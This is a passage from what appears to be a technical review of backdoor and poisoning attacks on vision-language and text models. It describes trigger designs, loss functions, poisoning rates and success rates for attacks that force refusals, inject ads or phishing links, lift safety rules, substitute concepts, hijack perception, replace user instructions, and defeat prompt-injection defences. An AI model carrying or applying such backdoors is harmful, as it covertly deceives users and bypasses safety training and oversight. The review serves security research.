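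To test the hypothesis, Wang, Yang and colleagues planted text backdoors in 13 models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They combined four behaviours with four text triggers, which gave 208 backdoored models, and excluded 26 that behaved too erratically. They measured most of their success rates by writing the trigger's embedding directly into 10% of the image's positions. This tests whether the language model ignores modality, but not whether an attacker can find an image that has the same effect.

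The hypothesis often held, but the results varied greatly. In one configuration with Gemma-3 (4B), replacing one image embedding triggered a refusal for 99.0% of photographs. For ordinary photographs, the appendix reports 102 usable combinations of model, behaviour and trigger. Replacing 10% of the embeddings raised the ASR by at least 50 points in 32 of them and did not raise it at all in 35. In 13 of those 35, the ASR could not rise because the model already showed the target behaviour on every photograph without a trigger.

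The paper's headline improvement of up to 330% also depends on a low baseline. It matches a case in Gemma-3 (4B) where replaced embeddings succeeded 80.0% of the time and the text trigger only 18.5%.

Finding real images was harder. Wang, Yang and colleagues ran their search on eight backdoored models, with 100 photographs each and at most 500 steps per photograph. The table compares those results with the ASR from replacing embeddings directly in the same models.

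| Model | Target behaviour | ASR with replaced embeddings | Images found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B) | Refusal | 83.0% | 100 |
| InternVL-3 (2B) | Refusal | 89.5% | 83 |
| InternVL-3 (1B) | Negative sentiment | 68.5% | 48 |
| InternVL-3 (8B) | Refusal | 65.0% | 4 |
| Gemma-3 (4B) | Refusal | 100.0% | 4 |
| Gemma-3 (4B) | Negative sentiment | 100.0% | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | Negative sentiment | 100.0% | 0 |
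| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B) | Negative sentiment | 79.0% | 0 |

The search succeeded for 239 of 800 photographs (about 30%). In the three models where replacing the embeddings always worked, it succeeded for four images in total. A longer search might do better, but these results suggest that the attack needs more than a language model that handles embeddings the same way regardless of modality, and that the main obstacle is producing the right embedding from pixels.

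The model's design also matters. Llama-3.2 (11B) keeps image embeddings out of the word sequence and processes them through separate attention layers. Replacing up to 40% of its image embeddings never activated a backdoor, although the text triggers still worked perfectly in three of the eight configurations. This result fits the argument about shared sequences, but it comes from only one model.

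### Why one response is not a rule

Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a fixed phrase. They list four objectives for future work: redirecting the model to a harmful instruction, manipulating retrieval, serving several targets, and using triggers that depend on the task. Their results provide little evidence about most of these because of how the attack works.

After a successful search, every activated input has nearly the same embedding, m. PandaGPT's language model receives a single embedding for each image, so its answer is approximately L(m, q), which does not depend on the image x. The attack still works when the target is a fixed phrase, but it could not make the model read out a number plate from the photograph, because the embedding no longer contains the number. In the condition-and-behaviour scheme, the condition is "the embedding is close to m" and the behaviour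 is a constant.

*PandaGPT* describes the connector as a single matrix, W, which turns an encoder embedding e into We. If poisoning adds ΔW to W, the connector's output for every input shifts by ΔW e. In the simplest case, this shift is a(u·e), where u is the direction of the seed's embedding and a is a fixed vector that pushes the language model towards the phrase. For embeddings of length 1, the output for an input with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the seed then shifts a fifth as far as the output for the seed. The size of the shift depends only on how closely the input's embedding resembles the seed's, and the language model determines how large a shift produces the phrase.

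Making the backdoor depend on the task would require more than this. In the usual design, which Lee and colleagues also use, the connector processes each image region separately and the question joins the sequence only afterwards, so the connector's output can't depend on what the user asked. The language model receives both m and the question, so it could still respond to m differently under different questions, but the experiments used only the matching question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a connector-only backdoor that needs a second condition besides its trigger, although its output was again a fixed phrase.

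Adding more targets looks like the easiest way to extend the attack, because the attacker could tie a second seed to a second phrase. It is unclear how many such regions a connector can hold before they interfere with each other or with normal captions. A poisoned connector wouldn't affect a retriever's ranking in the usual setup, where the retriever compares embeddings taken directly from the encoder, before the connector.

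Newer connectors might allow more complicated behaviour but might also be harder to attack in this way. In Qwen3-VL, the connector feeds visual information into several layers of the language model, according to *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). An altered input might then have to match a target at each of those layers. None of the three models in the connector experiments has a connector like this.

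A test of redirection would also need a clean connector for comparison, as the test of the fixed phrase did. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) altered images so that unpoisoned models, including LLaVA, followed a hidden instruction when answering questions about them. Some of these images also worked on models with other architectures. A poisoned connector would give an attacker something new only if it redirected the model more reliably than this, or with smaller changes to the image.

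## Added text, refusals, lifted safety rules and false perception

The connector experiments trained the model to produce a fixed phrase when triggered, but an attacker might want other behavior. *BackdoorVLM*, from November 2025, plants each of its five objectives in the same two models, so its results can be used to check whether some objectives are harder to plant than others.

### The five objectives

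The table applies the objectives to the photograph of the pedestrian crossing with a red light. As before, F is the clean model and t is a fixed text, while x* is a picture chosen by the attacker. The user asks "Can I cross now?" in every row except the jailbreak row, where they ask for help breaking into the parked van.

| Objective | Behaviour g | Triggered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | t | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." |
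| Malicious injection | F(x, q) followed by t | "No, the light is red. Get 20% off at ShoeBarn." |
| Jailbreak | An answer to a request that F should refuse | Instructions for opening the van |
| Concept substitution | F(x, q) with one concept replaced by another | "No, the light is green." |
| Perceptual hijack | F(x*, q) | "I don't see a road, only a cat on a rug." |

In a targeted refusal attack, the backdoor's fixed target output is a refusal. This would suit a competitor who wants a service to look unreliable, or a seller who wants an automated check to skip their photographs. Users may well mistake the refusal for an overcautious safety rule.

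Malicious injection keeps the model's real answer and adds the same text every time, such as an advertisement or a fraudulent link. Attackers usually use jailbreaks themselves, and the output depends entirely on the request.

Concept substitution would suit an attacker who wants people to believe one particular false claim. It depends on the input, because the model must detect whether the concept belongs in its answer and leave everything else unchanged. The example also shows a limit of the method, since swapping "red" for "green" makes the answer contradict itself, and a plain "No" would have contained nothing to swap.

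In a perceptual hijack, the answer still depends on the question but no longer on the user's picture. An attacker could use this to get a forbidden image past a moderation system. Other attacks keep the picture and replace the user's question.

### The same trigger with different objectives

The benchmark covers 12 attacks, which differ mainly in their triggers. Three use text, five use images and four use both. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 20,000 clean examples plus about 200 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of roughly 1%. They trained the connector and the language model but left the encoder frozen. The table gives the ASR in percent for three of the triggers.

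| Model and trigger | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, single word | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 73.0 | 98.4 |
| LLaVA, blended image | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 70.2 | 93.8 |
| LLaVA, small patch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen, single word | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 99.0 |
| Qwen, blended image | 64.3 | 29.9 | 69.0 | 36.3 | 72.2 |
| Qwen, small patch | 5.2 | 0.0 | 37.2 | 19.9 | 3.0 |

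The single-word rows are the clearest evidence that the objective matters. The word produced a refusal at least 99.9% of the time in both models, so both detected it reliably, but about a quarter of the substitutions failed.

With the blended-image trigger, the order of difficulty changes on Qwen, where injection was the hardest objective even though the added text never changes. The single-word trigger produced that text every time, so the text itself can't be the problem. One possible explanation, which the benchmark doesn't test, is that a refusal starts with the first token, while an added phrase comes after a whole normal answer, by which point a weakly learned trigger may have lost its influence.

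Small patches mostly failed. Even the 32.3% success rate for jailbreaks on LLaVA overstates the patch's effect, because the model complied with 26.1% of harmful requests without it. With about 5% of the data poisoned, the patch's success rate on LLaVA was at least 98.3% for refusal, injection and jailbreak, but 71.7% for substitution and 65.4% for hijack. In attacks that combined a text trigger with an image trigger, the text trigger accounted for nearly all of the effect.

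Comparisons between columns need some caution because each objective has its own test. A refusal counts only if it matches a set sentence exactly, and an injection counts only if the answer ends with a set phrase. A jailbreak counts if the answer opens with set words of agreement, whatever follows. For substitution, the researchers tested only one pair of concepts, replacing "car" with "banana", and a more plausible pair might have been easier.

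### Lifting safety rules

An ordinary safety test would make the model with the jailbreak backdoor look safer than the original. After the researchers planted the single-word backdoor, LLaVA's compliance with harmful requests that lacked the trigger fell from 35.6% to 0.0%. To teach the model to comply only when the trigger was present, they had included harmful requests without the trigger in the training data, paired with refusals.

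*ImgTrojan* (2024) describes an earlier way to reach the same goal, for an attacker who can only add training examples. The attacker captions an ordinary picture with a jailbreak prompt, which is text written to make a model ignore its safety rules. When the attacker later shows the trained model this picture and asks for a description, the model writes out the jailbreak prompt. The prompt is now part of the conversation, and the attacker follows it with a harmful request.

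*BackdoorVLM* skips the intermediate step and links the picture directly to compliance, which worked 99.7% of the time on LLaVA and 100.0% on Qwen. The trigger is the whole picture, so it leaves no room for the user's own photograph. The benchmark therefore doesn't use this attack for injection or substitution, where the model has to describe the real scene.

### Adding text to an otherwise normal answer

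The injection test checks only how an answer ends, so a model could pass it while describing the picture wrongly, which would make users suspicious. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the rest of the answer intact. They trained only the connector of BLIP-2, using correct captions with the attacker's text inserted at a random position.

Ordinary training on these broken sentences damaged the model's language. It sometimes wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon" or repeated the inserted text. The researchers therefore added a second term to the loss:

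L_SP = −average of cos(êᵢ, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the correct token at position i, and êᵢ is the embedding the model predicts. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. The new term is smaller when the prediction is closer in meaning to the correct token, so where the caption has "dog", predicting "puppy" adds less to the loss than predicting "spoon".

The new term modestly improved the captions. The researchers removed the inserted text from captions of triggered images and scored the rest with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. When the inserted text was a full sentence, the score on the Flickr8k photographs was 114.3 with the new term and 108.4 without it. The clean model scored 113.5 on clean images. The ASR was 97.9% with or without the term. A blended-image attack that Lyu and colleagues ran on the same photographs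 had a higher ASR, 100%, but it practically destroyed the captions, which had a CIDEr score of 4.5.

VLOOD, the attack that used 3,000 public examples and stopped leakage, has the same objective. Lyu and colleagues used the sum of absolute differences between predicted and correct embeddings instead of cosine similarity. Their comparison suggests that this did little to improve triggered captions, which scored 110.7 with the full method and 111.4 with ordinary training. The full method helped on clean images, raising the score from 111.9 to 115.0. Adjusting the weights of clean and poisoned examples alone stopped the leakage, but it cut the clean score to 104.0.

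These 2024 experiments showed that a connector can insert a fixed text into a mostly accurate caption. Newer work has changed the trigger more than the objective. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, September 2026) also inserts a fixed text, trains only the connector and uses the same kind of similarity term. Its trigger alters the strength of selected spatial frequencies across the whole picture, which makes it hard to see.

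The table gives their ASR in percent on two captioning sets and one set of questions about images.

| Model | Flickr8k | COCO | VQAv2 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6 | 89.3 | 99.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8 | 83.6 | 92.4 |
| LLaVA | 98.4 | 54.5 | 79.6 |

Prodhan and colleagues poisoned 40% of the training pairs, so these results apply to an attacker who controls the training and provide little evidence about one who slips a few examples into somebody else's data. The drop to 54.5% on COCO, which they attribute to its more varied pictures and captions, also shows that a near-perfect figure can depend heavily on the dataset.

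### Changing one concept

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BadToken*, give the attacker the most access of any attack in this group, since every weight in the model can change. Their example of the danger is a driving system that describes a red light as green. If the word to be replaced isn't in the normal answer, the model should leave the answer alone even when the trigger is present. The training data therefore include triggered pictures with unchanged descriptions. The loss is:

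α L_bd + (1 − α) L_cl + β L_emb

L_bd covers the triggered examples, and L_cl covers the clean ones. L_emb keeps the embeddings of clean pictures stable, as L_feat did in the connector attack. With α at 0.5, the swap from "dog" to "cat" succeeded in 98% of triggered captions and appeared in 1% of clean ones. With α at 1, which removes the clean examples from the loss, it appeared in 90% of clean captions.

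The attack worked better on captions than on the shorter answers to questions. Over five pairs of words, substitution on LLaVA succeeded in 97.4% of captions and 65.2% of answers. Appending a text succeeded in 99.6% of captions and 28.2% of answers. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap for appended text to the length of the answers, because a long addition fits poorly after a word or two. Each test set had only 100 examples.

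The high captioning figure didn't carry over when *BackdoorVLM* reran the method with its own patch and the car-to-banana swap. The attack succeeded 25.7% of the time with the trigger and 20.3% without it, so the trigger added only 5.4 percentage points. The rerun changed the trigger, the concepts and the training data together, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

*Shadowcast* (2024), the poisoning attack without a trigger, needs much less access. The attacker takes pictures of the false concept and alters them slightly until their embeddings resemble those of the real concept. The captions still match what a person sees, so a human reviewer finds nothing wrong. A model trained on these pairs learns to describe the real concept as the false one.

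Shadowcast seems to work only for narrow targets. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B describe other pictures as a cat. The model did so for 86.0% of test pictures when both the poison and the test used golden retrievers, but for only 3.4% when the poison used assorted pictures and the test used COCO. *BackdoorVLM* reports a 0.0% success rate for cars and bananas. The *TrojVLM* comparison lists Shadowcast at 100% because Lyu and colleagues adapted it to insert a fixed text, so an attack's success rate means little unless the objective is also stated.

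### Changing what the model sees

BadVision, the attack that Liu and Zhang propose themselves, poisons only the vision encoder. The attacker needs a copy of the clean encoder and about 5,000 pictures, but doesn't need to know which language model will use it. The main terms of the loss are:

−cos(Ẽ(x + Δ), E(x*)) − λ₁ cos(Ẽ(x), E(x))

E is the clean encoder, Ẽ is the poisoned one, and Δ is the trigger, a faint pattern. The first term moves the embedding of any triggered picture towards that of the attacker's picture, x*. The second keeps the embeddings of clean pictures where they were. A third term, omitted here, discourages the encoder from reacting to other patterns.

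On COCO photographs, the average cosine similarity to the target picture rose from 0.286 to 0.850, and LLaVA described the target's main subject every time. With an equally faint pattern optimised against the clean encoder, it did so for only 21% of photographs. The backdoor therefore gave the attacker a large advantage, whereas the poisoned connector often added little to what altered inputs could already do. The backdoor also worked in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA without further training, although the attack was developed on the 7-billion version.

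The false perception affects whole conversations because the language model reasons normally about the wrong image. LLaVA still answered nearly 35% of questions about triggered images correctly, but many of those were yes-or-no questions, on which it did little better than guessing. Its accuracy on open-ended questions was 14.73%.

Poisoning the encoder works better for some objectives than others. *BackdoorVLM* compares LLaVA models in which only one part was trained, using a small patch as the trigger and a 5% poisoning rate.

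| Part trained | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
| Language model | 99.6 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 45.7 |

Hijacking is easier through the encoder, which determines what the picture appears to contain, while swapping a concept inside an otherwise correct answer is easier through the language model. An attacker can train either part to refuse. In the benchmark's own run, BadVision reached only 52.7%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training on poisoned examples. Liu and Zhang's near-perfect results may therefore depend on their target picture or settings.

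### Objectives outside the five categories

The five categories cover what a model writes about a picture, which leaves out several things an attacker might want. *BackdoorVLM* itself labels the physical attack on driving models "decision hijack", which fits none of the five. The categories also omit attacks that make a model answer the attacker's question instead of the user's, as in *Phantasia*.

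A backdoor can also expose private data that the attacker already has. *DP^2-VL* (2026) describes an attacker who fine-tunes a vision-language model on someone's private photographs, with captions that give the person's name, property and relationships, and then releases the model to the public. The person's appearance is the trigger, so anyone who submits another picture of them receives these details.

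A backdoor can also let an attacker extract training data they have never seen. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024), the attacker supplies poisoned data or training code, and the victim trains a model on private images. Without the victim's knowledge, the model memorises small pieces of those images, each tied to an index. Once the model is in use, the attacker goes through the index, collects the pieces and reassembles the images. The paper demonstrates the attack on vision models and tests the idea on a language model, so it provides evidence about the parts of a multimodal system, not a complete one.

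Such a backdoor would have to outperform attacks that don't need one. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) reconstructed training images from unpoisoned vision-language models, with an attack accuracy of 61.21% in human evaluation. A memory backdoor is meant to return exact copies, but the attacker must first gain access to the training process.

An attacker might also want to waste the operator's computing power. A language model needs 20 times as many steps to write a 2,000-token answer as a 100-token one. In the general backdoor loss, y′ would be a correct but needlessly long answer. Users might notice only a delay, while the operator would pay for the extra computation and have less capacity for other requests. None of the benchmark's five tests would detect this, because they all examine the answer's wording. A suitable test would compare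 the tokens and processing time per request with and without the trigger, and measure how much computation an altered input could waste on a clean model.

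## Making the model follow a different instruction

A backdoor can also leave the picture alone and change what the model is asked to do with it. Researchers describe three attacks this way, which differ in what happens to the user's question and in when the attacker has to choose the instruction. The table uses the earlier photograph of the crossing, with a red light, a parked van and a sticker that is the trigger. The user asks "Can I cross now?"

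| Attack | What the model carries out | When the attacker chooses the instruction | Triggered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The attacker's question, "What number plates can you see?" | Before training | The van's number plate |
| Addition | The user's question plus a hidden instruction, "Make crossing sound safe" | Before training | "The light is red, but the road looks quiet enough to cross." |
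| Embedded instruction | Whatever the attacker has written next to the trigger | At the time of use | Depends on the note taped to the lamp post |

Replacement and embedded instructions are redirection in the strict sense, because the model doesn't answer the user's question. With addition, the model still answers it, which makes the attack harder to notice.

### Replacing the question

*Phantasia*, from April 2026, defines replacement in one line:

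f(G(x, τ), q) = f(x, q_t) = s_t

Here f is the backdoored model, G adds the trigger τ to the image x, and q is the user's question. The attacker's question, q_t, is fixed before training, and s_t is its answer. The middle expression contains x but not q, so the answer should vary with the image but not with the user's question.

The paper's main example is a driving system that asks a vision-language model for the closest object, so that the car can avoid hitting it. When the trigger is present, the model names the second-closest object instead. Suppose a cyclist is 5 metres ahead and a parked van is 12 metres ahead. A clean model answers "a cyclist", but the triggered model answers "a van", and a car that brakes for the van will hit the cyclist. If the next street has a pedestrian at 8 metres and a bus at 20, the triggered model answers "a bus". The attacker doesn't have to choose either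 answer in advance. Each answer names an object that is really in the scene, so a person who reads the answers later may see nothing odd.

The researchers give this only as an illustration and didn't test it. It would need a model that can rank objects by distance, which is harder than any task in their experiments. They also mention a robot with a hidden instruction to throw things at its user, but they tested only written answers.

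The attacker's question also has to make sense for most pictures. If it were "Which sport are the people playing?", the model would usually reply that the picture shows no sport.

### A teacher and a student

The attacker in *Phantasia* controls the training and publishes the finished model. They start with public pictures and use LLaVA to generate an answer, s_t, to their own question about each one. They then make two copies of the model they want to poison.

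The first copy, the teacher, trains on triggered pictures paired with the attacker's question and its answer. This is an ordinary task, since the teacher answers the question it receives. The attacker then freezes the teacher and trains the second copy, the student, on the same triggered pictures. The student receives an ordinary user's question but has to produce the answer to the attacker's question. Both copies also train on clean examples. The student's loss is:

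loss = L_LM + α L_attn + β L_logits

- L_LM is the usual two-part backdoor loss.
- L_attn is the average squared difference between the teacher's and the student's attention over the regions of the picture.
- L_logits measures how far the student's probabilities for each next word are from the teacher's.

Suppose the picture shows a beach, the user asks how many people there are, and the attacker's question is about colours. L_attn trains the student to attend to the sky and sand, as the teacher does, when it might otherwise attend to the people. L_logits gives the student more information than the listed answer alone, because it includes the teacher's probabilities for other answers. If the listed answer is "blue" but the teacher also gives "turquoise" a high probability, the student learns that "turquoise" is nearly as good.

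Simpler training worked almost as well on BLIP, an early vision-language model. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the full method had an ASR of 73.07%, compared with 71.97% for a single model trained directly on all the examples.

In another variant, the poisoned examples paired triggered pictures only with the attacker's own question, so they did not train the model to ignore a user's question. The attack still reached 67.79% when users asked something else. Much of the effect may therefore come from a simple association between the trigger and a type of answer, such as a list of colours. That is a simpler mechanism than reading one question and carrying out another, though the outcome for the user is the same.

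### What the success rates measure

The main experiments used two harmless target questions. When the user wanted a caption, the attacker wanted the model to write an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. When the user asked a question about the picture, the attacker wanted the model to say which colours were most prominent. The researchers trained all of BLIP, only the connector of BLIP-2, and small add-on matrices in LLaVA. The table compares their method's ASR, in percent, with that of plain fine-tuning on poisoned examples without a teacher.

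| Model | Test set | Plain fine-tuning | *Phantasia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Flickr8k captions | 14.89 | 20.42 |
| BLIP | Flickr30k captions | 11.50 | 12.95 |
| BLIP | VQAv2 questions | 52.87 | 55.18 |
| BLIP | OK-VQA questions | 72.66 | 73.07 |
| BLIP-2 | Flickr8k captions | 10.63 | 11.29 |
| BLIP-2 | OK-VQA questions | 65.51 | 68.50 |
| LLaVA | Flickr8k captions | 12.28 | 14.01 |
| LLaVA | OK-VQA questions | 41.05 | 43.12 |

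The captioning figures look like failures, but a second measure, LAVE, gives the opposite impression. It uses a language model to judge whether each output did what the attacker's question demanded. Every method, including plain fine-tuning, scored 100% on captioning with all three models, so the teacher made no difference by this measure.

The two measures capture different things. The ASR here is based on BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in an output with those in a reference answer. If the reference slogan for a photograph of a surfer is "Ride the wave" and the model writes "Find your freedom at sea", it has done the attacker's task but will score poorly. The low ASR probably reflects the variety of possible slogans more than the backdoor's effectiveness. That variety may also explain why tripling the amount of poison barely changed the ASR.

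A score of 100% from the judge can also mislead, because a model that wrote "Live for the moment" under every photograph would still be producing slogans. In a few of the paper's examples, the model attended to the waves as it wrote "waves", which suggests that it used the picture at least some of the time.

Similarity is a better measure for colours, because there are fewer ways to word the answer. The method's advantage over plain fine-tuning is small for colours. On VQAv2 it is 2.31 points, measured on 1,000 test questions. If each answer either succeeds or fails and the two results are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so chance could easily explain it. But the method was ahead in all eight comparisons, so it probably helps slightly.

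It may help more when the answer depends heavily on the picture. The researchers tried six other target questions, about topics such as the season or the number of people. In captioning, the largest lead over the next-best method was 22.82 points, for a question about the biggest object in the image. Of the questions tested, this one is the most like the driving example.

All these figures are hard to interpret because two comparisons are missing. One is a score for guessing. If blue were prominent in half of the test photographs, a model that always answered "blue" would score 50% without using the picture. Scoring each answer against the reference for a different photograph would reveal this. If 55% of answers matched their own photograph and 40% matched a random one, only 15 percentage points would depend on the picture.

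The other is a ceiling, which the researchers could have measured by openly asking a clean copy of BLIP the attacker's question and scoring its answers in the same way. The reference answers come from LLaVA, so even a perfectly redirected BLIP would often disagree with them. Without this ceiling, nobody can tell whether 55% is close to the best possible result or far below it.

### Adding a standing instruction

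Research on text models has had such a comparison since 2023. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, describe a model that behaves as if somebody had added a sentence to the user's request:

M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x fits the trigger scenario, and response to x otherwise

Here x is the request, p is the hidden instruction or "virtual prompt", and ⊕ joins the two texts. The trigger scenario is a topic, so ordinary users activate the backdoor by asking about it. To make the poisoned examples, the attacker has a capable model answer x ⊕ p and pairs its answer with x alone. The training data never includes p, so the victim's model learns the instruction's effect from the answers.

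Yan and colleagues poisoned 520 of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Each experiment used a hidden instruction to be subtly more negative about one of three topics. The table gives the percentage of negative answers. "Told openly" means the researchers put the instruction in the request. The "teacher" is the OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned answers.

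| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, told openly | Backdoored Alpaca | Teacher, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

The last column shows that 44.5% is about as high as the rate could go. Some test requests ask for a plain fact, such as whom Biden served under as vice president, and no instruction would make a sensible answer negative. The backdoor also had more effect than openly giving clean Alpaca the same instruction, because the poisoned examples came from a model that was better at following instructions.

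A hidden instruction to insert a harmless line of code was harder to learn. The backdoored model included the line in 39.6% of its Python answers, compared with 95.7% for the teacher. The line also appeared in 3.0% of answers about Java, which was outside the trigger scenario.

Yan and colleagues used a language model to score tone and a text search to check code, and they acknowledge that they have no single scoring method for every hidden instruction. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's service. The resulting model was negative about Biden in 29% of its answers, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

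The closest multimodal counterpart is *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, whose altered pictures work on unpoisoned models. The paper describes its method as the inference-time equivalent of "model spinning", an earlier training-time attack on language models. It tests whether the answer meets the attacker's aim and whether it still fits the user's question and the picture. Both tests would also suit a backdoor.

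On a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the altered pictures added a spam message to 33% of answers, while an explicit instruction to add it worked 9% of the time. A judge found about 94% of answers relevant across the spam and malicious-link attacks. If that figure holds for spam alone, between 27% and 33% of answers were relevant and contained the spam message. The altered pictures were much less effective at making answers negative, which happened 5% of the time with them and 3% without them.

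Each of these pictures took about an hour and a half to compute on two graphics processors. A backdoor with a reusable trigger would avoid that computation, but it would give the attacker more power only if it succeeded more often than these pictures did.

A more direct successor appeared in July 2026. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, hide the behaviour in the model's code, without any poisoned training. The code checks the user's text for a trigger and, if it finds one, changes the numbers at one layer inside the model:

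φ̃(x) = φ(x) + s·T(x), where s = λ(μ_A − μ_B)

φ(x) is the layer's normal output for the input x, and T(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. μ_A is the layer's average output for prompts that contain the concept the attacker wants, such as a brand, and μ_B is the average for prompts that don't. The factor λ sets the strength.

In a layer with only two numbers, if μ_A is (3, 2), μ_B is (1, 2) and λ is 1, then s is (2, 0), and a normal output of (0, 5) becomes (2, 5). The second number, which might represent something else in the scene, is unchanged. This is why the model can still answer the user's question while favouring the brand. Briglia and colleagues applied the method to biased answers and brand promotion, among other tasks, in models including LLaVA and Qwen3-VL.

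This attack is less flexible than a virtual prompt, however, because it adds the same s to every triggered input and so pushes every answer in the same direction. A virtual prompt can include conditions, such as recommending the brand only when the user mentions a price.

### Obeying instructions found in the input

With an embedded instruction, the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance what the model should do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, trained text models to obey any instruction surrounded by a trigger. Each poisoned example contained two ordinary instructions, and the target answer responded only to the one marked by the trigger. Because the marked instruction varied across examples, the model had to learn to follow whichever instruction was marked.

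The researchers poisoned 2% of 100,000 training examples and then applied two defences, StruQ and SecAlign. Both train a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the material it reads. The table gives the percentage of 500 tests in which each model printed a phishing address because the text it was reading contained an instruction to do so. The ordinary figures are for the most successful of five standard prompt injections without a trigger.

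| Model | Ordinary, no defence | Ordinary, StruQ | Ordinary, SecAlign | Backdoor, no defence | Backdoor, StruQ | Backdoor, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 25.2 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 100.0 | 39.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 |

The backdoor added nothing against two of the undefended models, because ordinary injection already worked every time. It becomes useful to an attacker once the developer has trained the model to resist injection. The one clear exception was a test with an injected request for an advertisement, in which SecAlign cut the backdoor's success on Mistral-7B to 50%.

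The models learned a general rule. When the marked instruction was an unrelated factual question, they answered it at least 90% of the time even after SecAlign, while ordinary injections succeeded less than 1% of the time. Without defences, the backdoored models answered the user's original question in at most 0.6% of cases, compared with 10.6% to 20.6% under the strongest combination of ordinary tricks.

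On Qwen2-7B, a poisoning rate of 0.5% worked about as well as 2%. At 0.1%, the success rate fell to around 70%, and the StruQ defense lowered it further to about 7%.

An attacker can get a weaker version of this effect without a secret trigger. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) made models more likely to follow injected instructions in general by adding 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones in the later stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. Anyone can then exploit this with an ordinary prompt injection, so the attack is closer to untriggered poisoning than to a backdoor.

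Their scoring helps show whether the model does the injected task instead of the user's or in addition to it. A soft score counts an attack as successful if the model completes the injected task, and a hard score also requires that it fail to do the user's task. Averaged over 49 pairs of tasks, poisoning raised Llama-3-8B's soft score from 0.56 to 0.71 and its hard score from 0.37 to 0.70. Before poisoning, the model often did both tasks, but afterwards it almost always failed to do the user's task when it completed the injected one. This change accounts for more than half of the rise in the hard score, and the soft score doesn't measure it.

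None of these experiments gave the models pictures. The nearest multimodal attack, in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), lets the attacker choose a caption after training, but a caption isn't an instruction to carry out. A multimodal version of the attack by Chen and colleagues could put the marked instruction on a sign or in a screenshot. It would need a model that reads text in pictures well, so models would become more exposed to it as their reading improved. In the tests for *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP couldn't recognise even plain black words on a white background.

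### Untested forms of redirection

None of these studies measured how reliably a multimodal model follows a harmful hidden instruction. Chen and colleagues give one example from each of two backdoored text models: Qwen2-7B carried out a harmful injected instruction, and Llama3-8B refused. They suggest that Llama's earlier safety training survived the poisoning. If so, an attacker might need to train a model both to follow the hidden instruction and to override its safety rules. The jailbreak results in *BackdoorVLM* show that a backdoor can override LLaVA's safety rules, but the benchmark didn't combine this with a replaced question.

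In a long conversation, users are likely to notice a backdoor that replaces their instruction sooner than one that adds to it. The tests in *Phantasia* score one answer per picture. If the triggered picture stays in the conversation and the backdoor stays active, the user's next question will also get a list of colours, and most people would notice by then. An added instruction that subtly slants the answers could go unnoticed for much longer.

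The best evidence on this comes from text models. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, poisoned counselling dialogues so that Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B would steer users towards a treatment the attacker preferred. Their longest poisoned dialogues each contained 15 steered replies, with users who hesitated or changed the subject. They report that the steering continued through varied conversations and that the models kept most of their normal performance. A picture might trigger the same behaviour as well, but its influence could fade as the conversation moves away from it.

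If the model can use tools, a backdoor that replaces the user's instruction could also send information outside the conversation. Suppose the user asks an assistant to look up the bus stop in a photograph, and the backdoor makes it read the van's number plate instead. If the assistant passes its answer to a search engine, it sends out the number plate before the user has seen anything wrong. None of the multimodal redirection experiments gave the model a tool to call.

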